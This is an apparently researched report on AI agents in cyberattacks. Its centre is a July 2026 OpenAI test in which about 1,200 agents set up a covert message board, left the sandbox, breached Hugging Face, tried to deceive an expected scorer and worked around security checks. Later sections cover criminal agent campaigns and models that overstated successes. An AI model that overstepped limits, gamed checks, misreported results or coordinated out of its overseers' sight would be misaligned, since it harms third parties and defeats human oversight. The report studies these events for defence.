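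Human approval is slower still. At the pace of one step every 37 seconds in vLLM's coding sessions, a hundred copies would take about 9,700 steps an hour. If only one step in a hundred needed approval, somebody would have to decide every 37 seconds, day and night.

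## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: 1,200 copies that coordinated

The coordinated teams in laboratory tests had about ten agents at most. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found one another and began working together. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told the agents to coordinate or to attack Hugging Face.

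Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22 percent).

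Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. But they all got their software packages from one shared server, which ran a program called Artifactory. An agent that looked closely at this server could see traces of what the others had fetched.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the internal model, among other things, to keep working at hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products because it wanted to measure the most that both models could do.

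### The first message board

Agents had been using Artifactory to communicate since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped partly by what they had read on the server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

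On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the server and made it unavailable.

This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator access. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server with a clean one and blocked the flaws it had identified. This also erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

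### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, a few had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. That night another agent, unaware of them, started the board that most agents later used. This agent had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents could read the names of folders it created on the server, so it created one whose name was a request for help. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

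Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Much of the later growth came from OpenAI launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Agents joined because they came across the board while looking for a way around their own tasks. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had concluded from the paper describing the test that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. Most were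 copies of one model and relied on the same paper, so adding more of them did not correct the mistake.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers by using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's systems. An agent called 38148c found working credentials on the morning of 10 July and read the first files from a Hugging Face server early the next day. Another agent, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands there, at about 16:00 on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

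On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the motive as contested, because Hugging Face's investigation concluded that the agents were looking for the answers. Interest in the scorer is hard to separate from a search for answers, since an agent might want another agent's record for either purpose.

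Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. *Deviant Machines* quotes one that refused to take part because the attack was "clearly unethical". METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

### How the investigators worked

METR had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not read this much in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing but did not pay METR for the work.

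These agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice some of the errors for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR warns that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Some of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading, although it found no sign of this.

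The totals are the most reliable figures. METR picked 100 messages at random and traced all but one to an agent in its collection, so it is unlikely to have missed a large group of participants. The figure of 700 attackers, the motives, and the estimates of who gave orders to whom are less certain because they depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts. OpenAI removed some figures before publication, including the size of the agents' budgets.

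### How the agents divided the work

METR sorted most of what the agents posted between 7 and 13 July by its form.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Most of the traffic therefore consisted of agents telling one another what they had found or asking for help. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) relates this to stigmergy, in which individuals coordinate through traces left in a shared environment, without needing a leader. Biologists first described it in nest-building termites. After 38148c read files from Hugging Face, a second agent repeated the method and posted it, and within hours hundreds of others had changed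 their plans. Individual agents made the main discoveries in the attack, and the other agents could read about them on the board.

Some agents also gave orders, and the most active coordinator during the first days was PHASEONE[big], which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. (OpenAI removed the part of its name marked by brackets.) It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators took over the attack on Hugging Face.

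Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose work traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The agents came to resemble a tiered organisation, although nobody had designed one and any agent could still post to all the others. During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and JAN183411 and others assigned newcomers to them.

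The agents also developed rules for sharing things that only one of them should change at a time. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or a server, use HOLD to tell others to wait, or use VETO to block a proposed action. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a backup looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and promised to leave the file alone.

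These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky action, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and got no reply. At the pace of vLLM's coding sessions, other agents would have taken about one step in that time. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Nothing enforced the rules, so they protected shared work only when every agent read them in time and chose to follow them.

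There was soon too much for the agents to read. By the evening of 9 July, the main list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, or more than three million tokens at about four characters each. One agent therefore created a mailbox, a separate folder for messages addressed to it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later a second agent did the same, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. Agents eventually sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

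On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Several agents then adopted digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents also wasted a lot of effort on duplicate work. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which was one reason it began to assign tasks. At least three agents appear to have found a way to falsify the recorded results of their commands before another agent announced one to the board. The announced version spread, perhaps because it came with ready-made code and instructions. The board could prevent duplication only when agents explained what they had found.

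### Copies that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, so PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. Many volunteers had already seen their task's flag illegitimately and assumed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose.

The scorer was the main subject of these experiments. It ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could observe it directly. Volunteer agents left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had shut down. Most attempts failed or produced false alarms, but on 11 July one revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A single agent could not have obtained this information however long it worked, because it would no longer have been running when the report arrived.

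The agents also learned from each other's failures. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to test whether it could force its environment to restart, announced the test and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to try it. The group lost the rest of one copy's budget, but the warnings meant that hundreds of other copies could avoid the mistake.

Recruiters sometimes pressured agents that hesitated. One told a reluctant agent that its own score was already worthless and that the experiment would "save hundreds". Another agent agreed to end its run early with most of its budget unused. A human team could not treat its members this way, but an operator that loses one of many copies loses only the work that copy would still have done. A dangerous experiment is therefore worth running whenever its result is more valuable to the remaining copies than that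 lost work.

### How the work outlasted individual copies

About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE[big] introduced itself to PHASEONE10841 and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 had less budget left and decided that PHASEONE[big] should take over the research. It posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE[big] used the file to avoid repeating work and was soon directing hundreds of agents. PHASEONE10841 kept running for a while, so its successor could ask it about things that were not in the notes.

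The board also helped agents that lost part of their memory. An agent's environment sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the agent's record but not its messages on the board. One agent found posts of its own that it had no record of sending, and others began backing up their notes on the board.

OpenAI's clean-up on 5 and 6 July was a more severe test because it erased the whole board. Agents rebuilt the channel within two days by a different method. They could not have used notes from the old board, but OpenAI reports that their model had gone through part of its training while that board existed. The clean-up did not change the model's weights, so new copies could start with the same tendency to look for other agents and ask them for help. Two groups also started boards on 8 July without knowing of each other, which suggests that the channel's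 return did not depend on one lucky discovery.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know which. By early that morning, all 11 agents that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone.

Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. The remaining agents could still use the credentials that others had posted, and they took more private data from Hugging Face on 12 and 13 July, including the source code. A new coordinator emerged on 13 July, but the attack ended that day because Hugging Face locked the agents out. One agent noticed that a credential no longer worked and posted a message telling the others that this route was closed.

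Material on OpenAI's own server lasted even longer. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access. METR also found that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signatures. These agents had not launched the original effort or received a handover from it, but finding what earlier agents had stored was enough.

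### Detection on 19 July

Almost 11 days passed between the first message on the rebuilt server and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. Hugging Face had by then discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

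On 19 July a monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving the Artifactory server. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs the same day. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

The delay is poor evidence that the agents were good at hiding. They often worked around automatic security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found very little reasoning about avoiding human attention. The agents discussed the attack openly in their written reasoning, which nobody at OpenAI was monitoring in these tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At Hugging Face, according to *Deviant Machines*, security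 software connected the early signs of the attack but did not rate them serious enough to call the staff on duty.

### How training rewarded doggedness

OpenAI partly attributes the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The reward makes whatever the model did in that attempt more likely in future, including methods the developer did not intend, if the grader does not detect them.

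OpenAI gives two examples from training. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In the other, an agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent searched its environment until it found a way to take control of the machine and change the time directly.

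An agent that gives up in such a situation gets no reward, while one that keeps looking occasionally finds a way through. If training rewards permitted and unpermitted ways through equally, it encourages both persistence and disregard for limits. OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorised probing rose during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

OpenAI trains its models to exchange messages through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to using improvised channels. Over the same model's training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that an agent was not supposed to share, increased sharply.

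The test results fit this explanation. Agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them work longer or when their task was harder. No model had solved 22 percent of the tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a task that at least one model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation.

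The evidence for the role of training is incomplete. OpenAI searched its own records after the incident, and nobody has retrained the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR did not investigate training and could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the exact prompt it gave the agents.

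### How much of this an attacker could repeat

The agents ran on a laboratory's computing power. OpenAI did not publish their cost, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. At $11.40 an hour each, the price of rented access in vLLM's comparison, 700 copies would cost about $190,000 a day. A criminal group with OC3's budget of $1 million could run them for about five days. On owned hardware at 11 cents an hour each, 700 copies of a weaker model would cost less than $2,000 a day. These figures leave out the many agents that never found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them took part.

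An attacker would not need most of the others. The July agents had to discover one another by chance and communicate through folder names so short that 87 percent of the board's entries were fragments of files. An operator who wanted copies to cooperate could give them a proper database and tell them to use it. The operator could also name the target, whereas these agents attacked Hugging Face looking for a scorer that was not there. A deliberate campaign should therefore waste less effort.

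Safeguards would make such an attack harder. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and instructions of its public products. METR judged that the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions too. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids the provider's filters but has to work with a less capable model.

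The incident also had no comparison group. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. This is clear for the experiments with the scorer because of how they worked, but much less clear for the attack itself. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. One agent made two of the three main breakthroughs, and nobody knows how far it would have got with the computing power of the other 699 agents.

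Hugging Face was a real company with defences, unlike the unmonitored networks used in most laboratory tests. Its defenders took until 13 July to remove the agents, more than two days after the first files leaked. This is only one case, and the company did not expect an attack of this kind.

Later experiments suggest that the communication was not an isolated event. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that a single configuration line mentioning a shared message board was enough to start agents coordinating on it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divides the incident into four steps: writing to a shared server, asking for help, posting working attack methods and using them. It notes that some of these steps look minor on their own. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another episode, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made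 about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, exchanging answers and ways around restrictions.

Whether communication improves results depends on the model. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents based on 13 models a message board without telling them to use it. Only three models scored meaningfully higher with the board than without it. The others either hardly communicated or exchanged messages without clear gain.

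## Criminal and state campaigns that used AI agents against many targets

Since September 2025, AI developers and security companies have described several campaigns in which criminals or state hackers deliberately used AI agents to attack many organisations at once, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered. The first detailed account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

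Most of the later accounts come from researchers who found attackers' own servers open on the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a server belonging to a Chinese-speaking hacker. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 open control panels for Cairn, a program that coordinates AI agents. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), written for the news agency Reuters, identifies victims of the busiest Cairn campaign. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on attacks that the security company TrendAI analysed, and Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator with 12 agents. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reports on a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent, and *Google says Russian-speaking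 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises the findings.

| Campaign | Agents | Targets | Successes | Time and cost | Human role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Many copies of Claude Code | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | 1 to 6 hours of AI work per stage | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results | Anthropic |
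| Lone hacker, May 2026 | One, using DeepSeek | Over 460, including manual attacks | 14, all manual | Minutes to select targets | Set the agent's task; did the successful attacks | Unit 42 |
| Cairn, from September 2026 | A separate project for each site | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies | About 23 hours per success; $5,000 in tokens | Wrote short instructions | Fagerland, Satter |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 with divided tasks | At least 19 organisations | – | – | Ran the platform | The Hacker News |
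| BOSSAI, autumn 2026 | 12 with separate roles | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Some universities and emergency services | – | Built the system; told agents not to disturb him or her | Acronis |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Several, using several models | French websites | – | – | None between finding a flaw and breaking in | Google, Otto |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 19 organisations listed for CyberStrikeAI are those whose weaknesses the agents tested, and the agents did not necessarily break into them. Access to a government agency is also worth far more to a spy than access to a shop's website.

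### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning the accounts involved. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. If "a handful" of successes means four to six, the group breached 13 to 20 percent of its targets.

The group built its own harness, which used Claude to divide each attack into small tasks and gave those tasks to further copies of Claude. The harness kept a separate record for each target, so attacks could run in parallel and resume days later. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second. Anthropic did not say how many copies this took, but if each copy made one request every 37 seconds, the pace of vLLM's coding sessions, even two requests per second would require about 74 copies.

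According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking and sorting data from a database, and the review took 5 to 20 minutes.

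These reviews took only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports four to six human decisions per hacking attempt, which comes to 120 to 180 for 30 targets. If each took 2 to 20 minutes, one person could have made them all in 4 to 60 hours. Approvals were therefore unlikely to limit a campaign of this size, although one against 1,200 targets would have needed up to 40 times as many.

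Checking the results was a more serious problem. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to verify every claimed success. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking may also explain part of why people accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the time in the two examples but 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, according to Anthropic.

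### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Other security researchers soon objected. The Stack quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it had no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check its account.

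Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that critics also questioned how much the AI had done without people. Some critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role and suspected a marketing exercise. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, an Anthropic competitor, told a US senator who had expressed alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture" (shaping regulation to suit their own company) were manipulating him.

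Anthropic said it published to help others strengthen their defences, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised to share more such cases. This at least partly answers the charge about its motives, but the traces are still missing.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures the amount of work, so it can be accurate and still be weak evidence of autonomy. People might make only five decisions in an attack, a small share of the work, and the attack could still fail without them. Nobody tested whether this group could have succeeded without human approvals and checks. Anthropic itself published the evidence that most weakens its claim, the false reports of success. The criticism about verification still stands. Later campaigns do not settle what happened in 2025, but they make it much more plausible that agents could have done most of the work.

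### The Cairn campaign

In September 2026 the security company Gambit reported on a criminal campaign against online marketplaces and named Cairn as one of the attackers' tools. Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, then searched the internet for Cairn control panels and found that many had no password. Some belonged to legitimate security testers, but more than 20 appeared to be malicious, and all of those were apparently run for money.

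Cairn treats each target as a project with a starting point and a goal. Agents working on a project record their discoveries on a shared list, decide what to do next and add the results. A person can also add hints to the list. The list resembles the message board in the OpenAI incident, except that Cairn's developer designed it for agents to share information. The developer has said that the program was not meant for attacks.

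Fourteen of the panels, with over 1,100 projects in total, appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group or person. The targets were mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the aim seems to have been lasting access to payment systems. An automated process supplied the projects. One typical task covered shops with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, and software had already confirmed that each shop accepted orders. The operator was therefore selecting targets with some prospect of revenue before committing many resources to them.

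The operator started on 25 September and gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, Satter reports, they had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. The agents appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated the cost of the tokens at roughly $5,000. From these figures:

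- **Cost per site tried:** $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4.
- **Success rate:** 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8 percent.
- **Cost per success:** $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50.

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of about $5 per project, which is consistent with the other figures, allowing for rounding. The final success rate may be higher, since some of the 1,200 attempts were probably still running.

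If every attempt lasted 23 hours, the campaign took 27,600 hours of work. Over three weeks, or 504 hours, that is an average of about 55 projects running at the same time. If the failed attempts ended almost immediately, the average was about five. A single server with eight B300 GPUs has room for 300 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so even 55 projects would not have needed much hardware. Renting that server for three weeks would have cost about $17,000, more than three times what the operator apparently spent on tokens.

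$5,000 is a very low price for this amount of work. Even if the failed attempts cost nothing, the successful ones cost only about $2.20 an hour, compared with $11.40 for an agent session at Claude Opus 5's prices. Either a cheap model must have done most of the work, or the agents must have spent much of their time waiting. AISI paid $1.19 for 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, $4 would buy about 350 million tokens for each site, so the low total is at least plausible.

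### What $50 per success leaves out

Fagerland's cost estimate covers only tokens. The operator also had to set up the system, run servers for 14 panels, and find and filter more than a thousand shops. If a person spent even one hour on each victim, at an assumed $50 an hour, the cost per success would double. Making money from the access could take much longer.

The number of successes is uncertain too, because it appears to come mainly from what the panels recorded, and agents have overstated their results before. Satter independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity and contacted the companies. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed that the attack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. The engine manufacturer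 Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that a supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the others did not reply.

These answers confirm that the campaign was real but suggest that some of the break-ins were worth little. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. If only one in ten successes led to anything the operator could sell, the token cost per useful success would be $500, which would still be cheap for a break-in at a large company.

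The agents sometimes went beyond simple methods. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and spent hours getting into one. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, had expected agents to need at least some supervision but concluded that they no longer did.

Other criminal campaigns were on a similar scale. Satter reports that Gambit traced break-ins at seven organisations to Russian-speaking extortionists who used the coding tool Cursor. Satter also reports that Gambit traced break-ins at 25 companies, and the theft of at least 600,000 card records, to another campaign that used AI agents. In August, attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile target lists for a campaign against hundreds of organisations that use the printing software PaperCut, according to Information Age's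 *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026).

### Unit 42's case of failed autonomy

The hacker whose server Unit 42 examined was far less successful with agents. The hacker worked from Zhuhai, China, connected DeepSeek to an open-source harness called Hermes, and sent the agent instructions through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered one session, from 7 May 2026, and found no instructions from the hacker after the first task.

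The agent began with a known flaw in one program. It found 84 installations, only one of which ran a vulnerable version, and that one did not have the settings the attack required. The agent decided that the group was too small to be worth more effort. It compared ten families of software and chose a program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and examined roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack failed on all three because it needed open access and they required a login. A scan of more than 50 others found nothing usable, and the recovered session ends there.

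Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. A worm like Morris's could not have decided that it had too few targets and looked for better ones. But the analysis led to no break-ins. The same hacker, working mostly with conventional scanning programs, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. These 14 confirmed successes were 3 percent of more than 460 targets, and none came from the autonomous attacks. The real total may be higher, because the hacker had deleted one list of targets.

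Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. This is true of the individual machines, but mass attacks normally run into safe settings and old, patched flaws, and an agent that spends minutes on each target will meet these obstacles repeatedly. The Cairn agents typically spent 23 hours on a site they got into, which gave them time to look for another way in. The models may also have improved between May and October. The two campaigns attacked different kinds of systems, so their success rates cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

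### Specialised roles and true copies

CyberStrikeAI assigned its 44 agents different parts of an attack, from exploring a target to stealing data and writing a report. The number of agents in a campaign may therefore reflect how the work was divided rather than how many targets there were. The agents also produced forms and fake login pages in Japanese, and they wrote a report in the same format on each of the 19 known targets.

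Agents with specialised roles may all use the same model with different instructions and tools, and some may have nothing to do until others finish. A copy of an agent does the same kind of work as the original, usually on another target. Adding copies therefore adds targets, whereas adding roles only divides each attack into smaller parts. Cairn's operator tried over 60 times as many targets as CyberStrikeAI is known to have tested, although the CyberStrikeAI activity lasted only a short time. The espionage group that Anthropic reported used both approaches, with helpers for particular tasks and a separate record for each target.

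BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents, shows how specialised agents can create work for their operator. Acronis, a security company, traced the system to one person in Taiwan. Some agents built and maintained the servers, while others looked for weaknesses or attacked, though their roles sometimes overlapped. Confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services exposed medical and personal data, but most of the hundreds of targets are not among the confirmed victims.

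The operator used commercial models to help build the system, but they repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Chinese open-source models also refused, and some of their refusals included lectures on the law. The operator then switched to models that had been modified to remove refusals and ran them on local hardware. These models were less capable, and the hardware limited them further. They made frequent mistakes and produced more output than one person could easily review.

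The operator had told the agents not to ask for help, which saved time but removed a check on their decisions. For example, they ignored a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their task. More agents like these would have produced more unchecked results. Refusals did not stop every attacker, since the Cairn campaign appears to have used Claude Code.

TrendAI's analysis of attacks on Japan included two other operations in which AI played a smaller part. In one, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to plan it and develop tools. The attacker also targeted AI services, apparently to get cheap inference, which would make later attacks cheaper. In the other, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to write programs. Counting all three operations as "AI attacks" would hide large differences in what the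 AI did.

### Google's attack with no human in the loop

In April 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group said the company had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By 16 November, Google believed it had found the first attack that AI had carried out from beginning to end.

The system, exploit_agent, watches for security updates to widely used software. It compares the old and new code to work out which flaw the update repairs, then tries to exploit that flaw on systems that have not been updated. It divides the work among several agents and models. Russian comments in the code suggest a Russian-speaking developer or user, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information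 Age that this was the first case the company had identified in which language models handled everything from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access.

Such a system puts pressure on defenders because an operator can start copies on hundreds of systems as soon as the exploit works, while each victim's staff may need days to test the update. But exploits produced quickly can be unreliable. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably produced many of them.

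"No human in the loop" describes only part of a campaign. A person still had to set up exploit_agent, give it access to models and decide what it was for. The same was true of the Cairn campaign, where the operator's role was even more visible because the instructions were on the panels. Anthropic had already claimed in 2025 to have found the first attack carried out largely without human intervention, where "largely" allowed for four to six human decisions per target. The companies' claims to have found the first such attack do not contradict one another, because each company uses its own threshold and can compare only the attacks it has seen.

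SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attack in which agents did only part of the work. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then launched a group of agents from there to do the repetitive tasks. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without help.

### Counts of newly exploited flaws

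Individual campaigns cannot show whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. One possible measure is the number of exploited zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's developer knows about them. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026.

The rise is unlikely to be random variation. If the flaws appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, only about one month in 440 would have 22 or more. But they are not fully independent, because one group may use several flaws in the same campaign, and August is a single month. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

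The count still does not show how many of the 22 attacks used AI. It includes only detected cases, so better detection raises it even if attackers do nothing new. In May, Google worked with a software developer to disclose a flaw before a criminal group could exploit it on a mass scale as planned, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Google attributes the attempt to AI.

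### Which campaigns researchers see

Researchers learned about several of these campaigns because the attackers were careless. Cairn's operators left their control panels open. The Zhuhai hacker tried to limit traces of the operation, but the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed everything, including the target lists and its own session logs. TrendAI also got its evidence from exposed servers. Fagerland found no obvious state operations among the Cairn panels but noted that states presumably know how to secure a control panel.

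Large campaigns are also easier to find. If each target gave researchers an independent 0.1 percent chance of discovering a campaign, they would discover 70 percent of campaigns with 1,200 targets, 3 percent of those with 30, and 0.3 percent of those with three. The real chances are unknown, but any effect of this kind makes broad attacks look more common, relative to careful attacks on a few victims, than they really are. The known cases are therefore weak evidence that attackers mostly use agents for breadth.

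Attackers' carelessness can give researchers data on failed attempts. Companies usually report attacks only after a break-in, so their reports leave out most failures. An attacker's own server records failures too, which is why a success rate is available for Cairn. That rate may be typical of careless operators but not of skilled ones.

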